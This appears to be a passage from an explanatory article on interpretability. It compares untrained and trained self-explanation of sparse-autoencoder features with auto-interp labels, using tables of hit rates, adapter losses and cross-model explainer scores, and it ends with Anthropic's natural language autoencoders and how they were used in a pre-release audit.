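Pepper and colleagues mainly used a version of generation scoring in which the model under study writes ten very short conversations for each label. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which the feature is active at all. Every method got six attempts per feature, which avoids the 32-to-one imbalance of the 2024 comparison, and only the best attempt counted. Self-explanation used six scales, and auto-interp used either six copies of the existing label or the label plus five paraphrases.

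The features came from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs, and from SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire released for two sizes of Llama. The last row of the table is for a small trained adapter, explained below.

| Best hit rate of six attempts (%) | Llama Scope, 8B | Goodfire, 8B | Goodfire, 70B | Gemma Scope, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-explanation | 31.3 | 40.4 | 49.1 | 31.4 |
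| Existing label, six copies | 41.9 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 39.7 |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 44.7 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 43.2 |
| Trained adapter | 49.2 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 42.5 |

The untrained method trails the existing labels on all four sets, by about 6 to 19 percentage points. Keeping the best of six is realistic because generation scoring needs no reference label, so a researcher could use it on an unlabelled feature. But it somewhat inflates every number in the table, because the winner is selected and scored on the same conversations.

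Generation scoring also fails to penalise labels that are too narrow. If a feature is active on many bridges, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" can get a perfect hit rate, because every conversation about that bridge activates the feature. Detection scoring penalises such a label, because a judge that relies on it misses stored passages about other bridges. It gives an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's picks that are right with the share of activating passages it finds, and has a maximum of 1. On Llama Scope, untrained self-explanation scored 0.684 and the existing labels 0.821. This test may favour auto-interp a little, because auto-interp labels are written from the same kind of passages.

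*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gives two further scores for the untrained method, again using Llama 3.1 8B. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each explanation matched the feature's Neuronpedia label, and the best of five scales averaged 40.1 out of 100. For the second, a simulator model used the explanation to predict how active the feature would be on each token of a text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. Self-explanation scored 36.4 on this test, and the Neuronpedia labels themselves scored only 43.3.

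A simple baseline helps explain why the two measures differ so much. For each new feature, it copies the label of the training feature with the most similar direction. These copied labels scored far higher than the self-explanations with the judge (58.5) but lower on simulated activations (33.7). A copied label has the usual phrasing and often the right general topic, so it resembles the reference label even when it describes a different feature. A self-explanation reads like a dictionary entry, and the judge may score it lower even though it gives more information about when the feature is active.

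Mistakes in the reference labels also make the judge's scores less accurate. A person examined 100 zero-scoring explanations from a trained explainer and found that only about 27 were clear failures of the explainer, while poor reference labels accounted for about 43. For example, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the Neuronpedia label described it as technical terms about computation.

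### Better labels from better models

Auto-interp has also improved since 2024, when the labels in the original comparison came from GPT-3.5. *SAEExplainer* compares Neuronpedia's default labels, which by then came from GPT-4o-mini, with labels that stronger models wrote on the same platform. It measures generative accuracy, a form of generation scoring. At the first of two layers tested in Gemma 2 9B, the default labels scored 21.0%, GPT-5's 38.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40.0%. The gain was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.9% to about 55%. In Gemma 2 27B, Claude's labels raised the score from 37.6% to 44.4%, but GPT-5's lowered it to 35.3%.

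Untrained self-explanation was not among the baselines, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5 or Claude. But it trails ordinary labels in the tests above and would probably trail GPT-5 and Claude by more.

The paper's own explainer takes a decoder direction as input, as self-explanation does, but learns from whether its explanations work. The training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to produce Neuronpedia's default labels from decoder directions.
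2. For new features, sample several explanations each, have another model write texts that fit them, and measure how strongly those texts activate the feature.
3. Train the explainer to prefer the explanation with the strongest activation over a plausible one that did worse, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved explainer.

For one Llama feature, the explanation after step 1 was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After the second round of preference training, the explanation described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text written from it activated the feature.

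This explainer scored 46.1% on the Gemma 2 9B layer where Claude's labels scored 40.0%. Some of that lead may come from training on nearly the same thing the test measures. On the input score, which measures how well an explanation captures the texts that activate a feature, the explainer was about even with GPT-5's labels (77.3 to 77.0) and slightly behind them at the second layer (84.3 to 86.3).

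### An adapter with 4,097 numbers

Pepper and colleagues wanted to improve self-explanation without changing the model at all. They froze it and trained only a small function, called an adapter, that transforms the direction before insertion:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $h$ is the decoder direction, scaled to length 1, $\alpha$ is a single number, and $b$ is a bias vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\alpha$ and $b$ contain 4,097 trainable numbers in total, shared by all features. Training adjusts them so that the frozen model assigns a higher probability to each feature's existing label.

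The researchers compared adapters of different sizes by their loss on features held out from training. A lower loss is better, and a loss of $L$ corresponds to choosing among about $e^L$ equally likely tokens at each step.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direction unchanged | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only, $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias, $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
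| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Learning one scale for all features barely helps, narrowing the choice from about 126 tokens to 94. Adding the bias narrows it to about 6. The full matrix has far more capacity but does worse than the rank-64 version because it partly memorises its training features, on which its loss was only 0.64.

The bias is the same for every feature, so it carries no information about any particular one and works more like a fixed instruction about what sort of answer to give. When the researchers inserted a zero vector, which leaves only the bias, the adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". A version trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A trained adapter can therefore give a fluent, specific answer when there is no feature to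 explain.

In another experiment, the adapter was trained on labels converted to all capitals. At a scale of 0.5 every explanation came out in capitals, and at 5.5 only 1.4% did, because a larger scale gives the feature more weight relative to the bias. The best-of-six hit rate was 61.7%, almost the same as the normal adapter's 62.8%. So the bias does encode the format of the labels, and much of the fall in loss may reflect only that.

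The rise in hit rates is better evidence that the explanations improved. Some of the rise could still come from phrasing, since it is probably easier to write a conversation that fits a feature label than one that fits a dictionary definition. But the scale-and-bias adapter trained only on Wikipedia topics, without any feature labels, still reached 49.7% on Goodfire's 8B features, compared with 40.4% for the untrained method.

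Training an adapter worked well for feature 41101, the event-handler feature from the discussion of scale. Its auto-interp label, which 51 features share, was "The assistant should complete a code snippet" and had a hit rate of 2%. Untrained self-explanation reached 17% at best. An adapter with a rank-16 matrix described event listeners and callback functions at all three scales, with hit rates of 98% to 100%.

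The simpler adapter trained on capitals also labeled this feature correctly, but only at middle scales. At a scale of 0.5 it wrote that the assistant was explaining a new concept or feature, and at 1.3 and 2.1 it correctly wrote "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5 it defined the preposition "on", perhaps because many event handlers have names like "onClick". Training widens the range of scales that work, but the researchers still had to try six scales.

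An adapter can outperform the labels it learned from because individual labels contain errors, and a function with so few parameters can't reproduce each one. A fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points around it for the same reason. But the adapter was only level with the paraphrased labels on Goodfire's 8B features, and slightly behind them on Gemma. It also didn't beat the existing labels in detection scoring on Llama Scope, with an F1 of 0.794.

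### Fine-tuning the explainer

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tunes the explainer, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, on Neuronpedia labels. The fine-tuned model scored 76.2 with the judge, compared with 40.1 for the untrained method. Its gain on simulated activations was smaller, from 36.4 to 45.1, but it still beat the labels themselves, which scored 43.3.

With only 0.8% of the training features, the explainer reached a judge score of about 54, which is 71% of its final score, and a simulator score of about 36, which is 80% of its final score. It was already well ahead of the untrained method on the judge score but no better at predicting activations. One explanation is that the model learns how labels sound before it learns much about the features.

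Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models in a similar way and checked whether their explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. The 27-billion-parameter model's agreement on the main test set was 1.6% before training, 36.4% after 1,500 examples and 52.3% after 48,000. The 1.6% is a poor estimate of how well self-explanation can work, because Meng and colleagues used a different prompt and added the direction at layer 16 at one fixed strength. The 2024 method instead replaces an early vector and searches for a good scale.

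The 52.3% applies to features that already had a clear pattern and a good label. When the researchers examined 200 random features from another layer of the same model, 155 had no coherent pattern in their top passages, and only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate Neuronpedia label. They therefore used a language model to filter out features with no clear pattern or a poor label before training and testing. The judge was also lenient, and accepted explanations that were broader or narrower than the reference.

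Insertion strength was much less of a problem than in the untrained method. Agreement was between 50.6% and 53.6% at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and dropped to 18.9% only at 0.01. But each of these results comes from a separate explainer, trained and tested at the same strength. They show that the strength chosen before training matters little within that range, but not how well a single explainer works when the strength changes after training.

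Training may also help with spelling patterns like the one the original method missed in the "Char" feature. One selected example is active at the start of words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", and the explainer called it "gu- prefix". Neuronpedia's auto-interp label had already identified this pattern. For another selected feature, which is most active on the word "forever", the explainer gave that exact word, while Neuronpedia's label referred to lasting, enduring and eternal states. The reverse happened with the "compile" feature in 2024, when auto-interp did better at naming the exact word.

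### Does the explainer have to be the same model?

The name "self-explanation" suggests that a model has special access to its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this idea, which it calls the privileged access hypothesis, by fine-tuning several models to explain the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below uses whole activations from ordinary text instead of SAE features.

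| Explainer | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The model explains itself better than the unrelated Qwen does, but its close relatives do about as well. That is hard to reconcile with the model having access to itself that other models lack. The relatives' internal activity is very similar to the model's, and explainers with more similar activity generally gave better explanations.

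The two 70B rows support the same conclusion. The 70B model has a wider residual stream, so it needs a matrix to convert the smaller model's directions. It did much better when the researchers first trained that matrix to match the two models' activations on the same text. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, the instruction-tuned version explained the base model better than the base model explained itself, with judge scores of 57.1 and 43.5.

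Meng and colleagues also used their 27B explainer on the features of smaller Gemma models. They trained only a conversion matrix, on ordinary text, with no feature labels from the smaller model. For the 1B model, agreement on the main test set was 18.2%, compared with 17.6% when the 1B model explained its own features. With 1,000 test features, a difference that small could easily be chance, although the 27B explainer was also ahead on the two other test sets. For the 4B model, the conversion lost more than the larger explainer gained, and agreement fell from 37.6% with the model's own explanations to 32.8%.

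Sharing an internal representation with the model being explained seems to matter more than being the same model. Using the same model provides that match without extra work, which is a practical advantage, but a related or stronger model can sometimes explain the latents if its representation is close enough or the researcher can translate between the two representations.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

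All the trained explainers above learn from labels, at least at the start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic whose main training needs no labels. It explains whole activations rather than single SAE features, and uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation in place of a token, much as in self-explanation, and writes a description. The other receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. This rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation.

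The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Both copies first train on summaries of text written by Claude, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

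The descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. A wrong detail like this can still help the second copy because it points to the right topic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to reliably check any single claim.

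The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming conclusions by other means. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then searched the data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.
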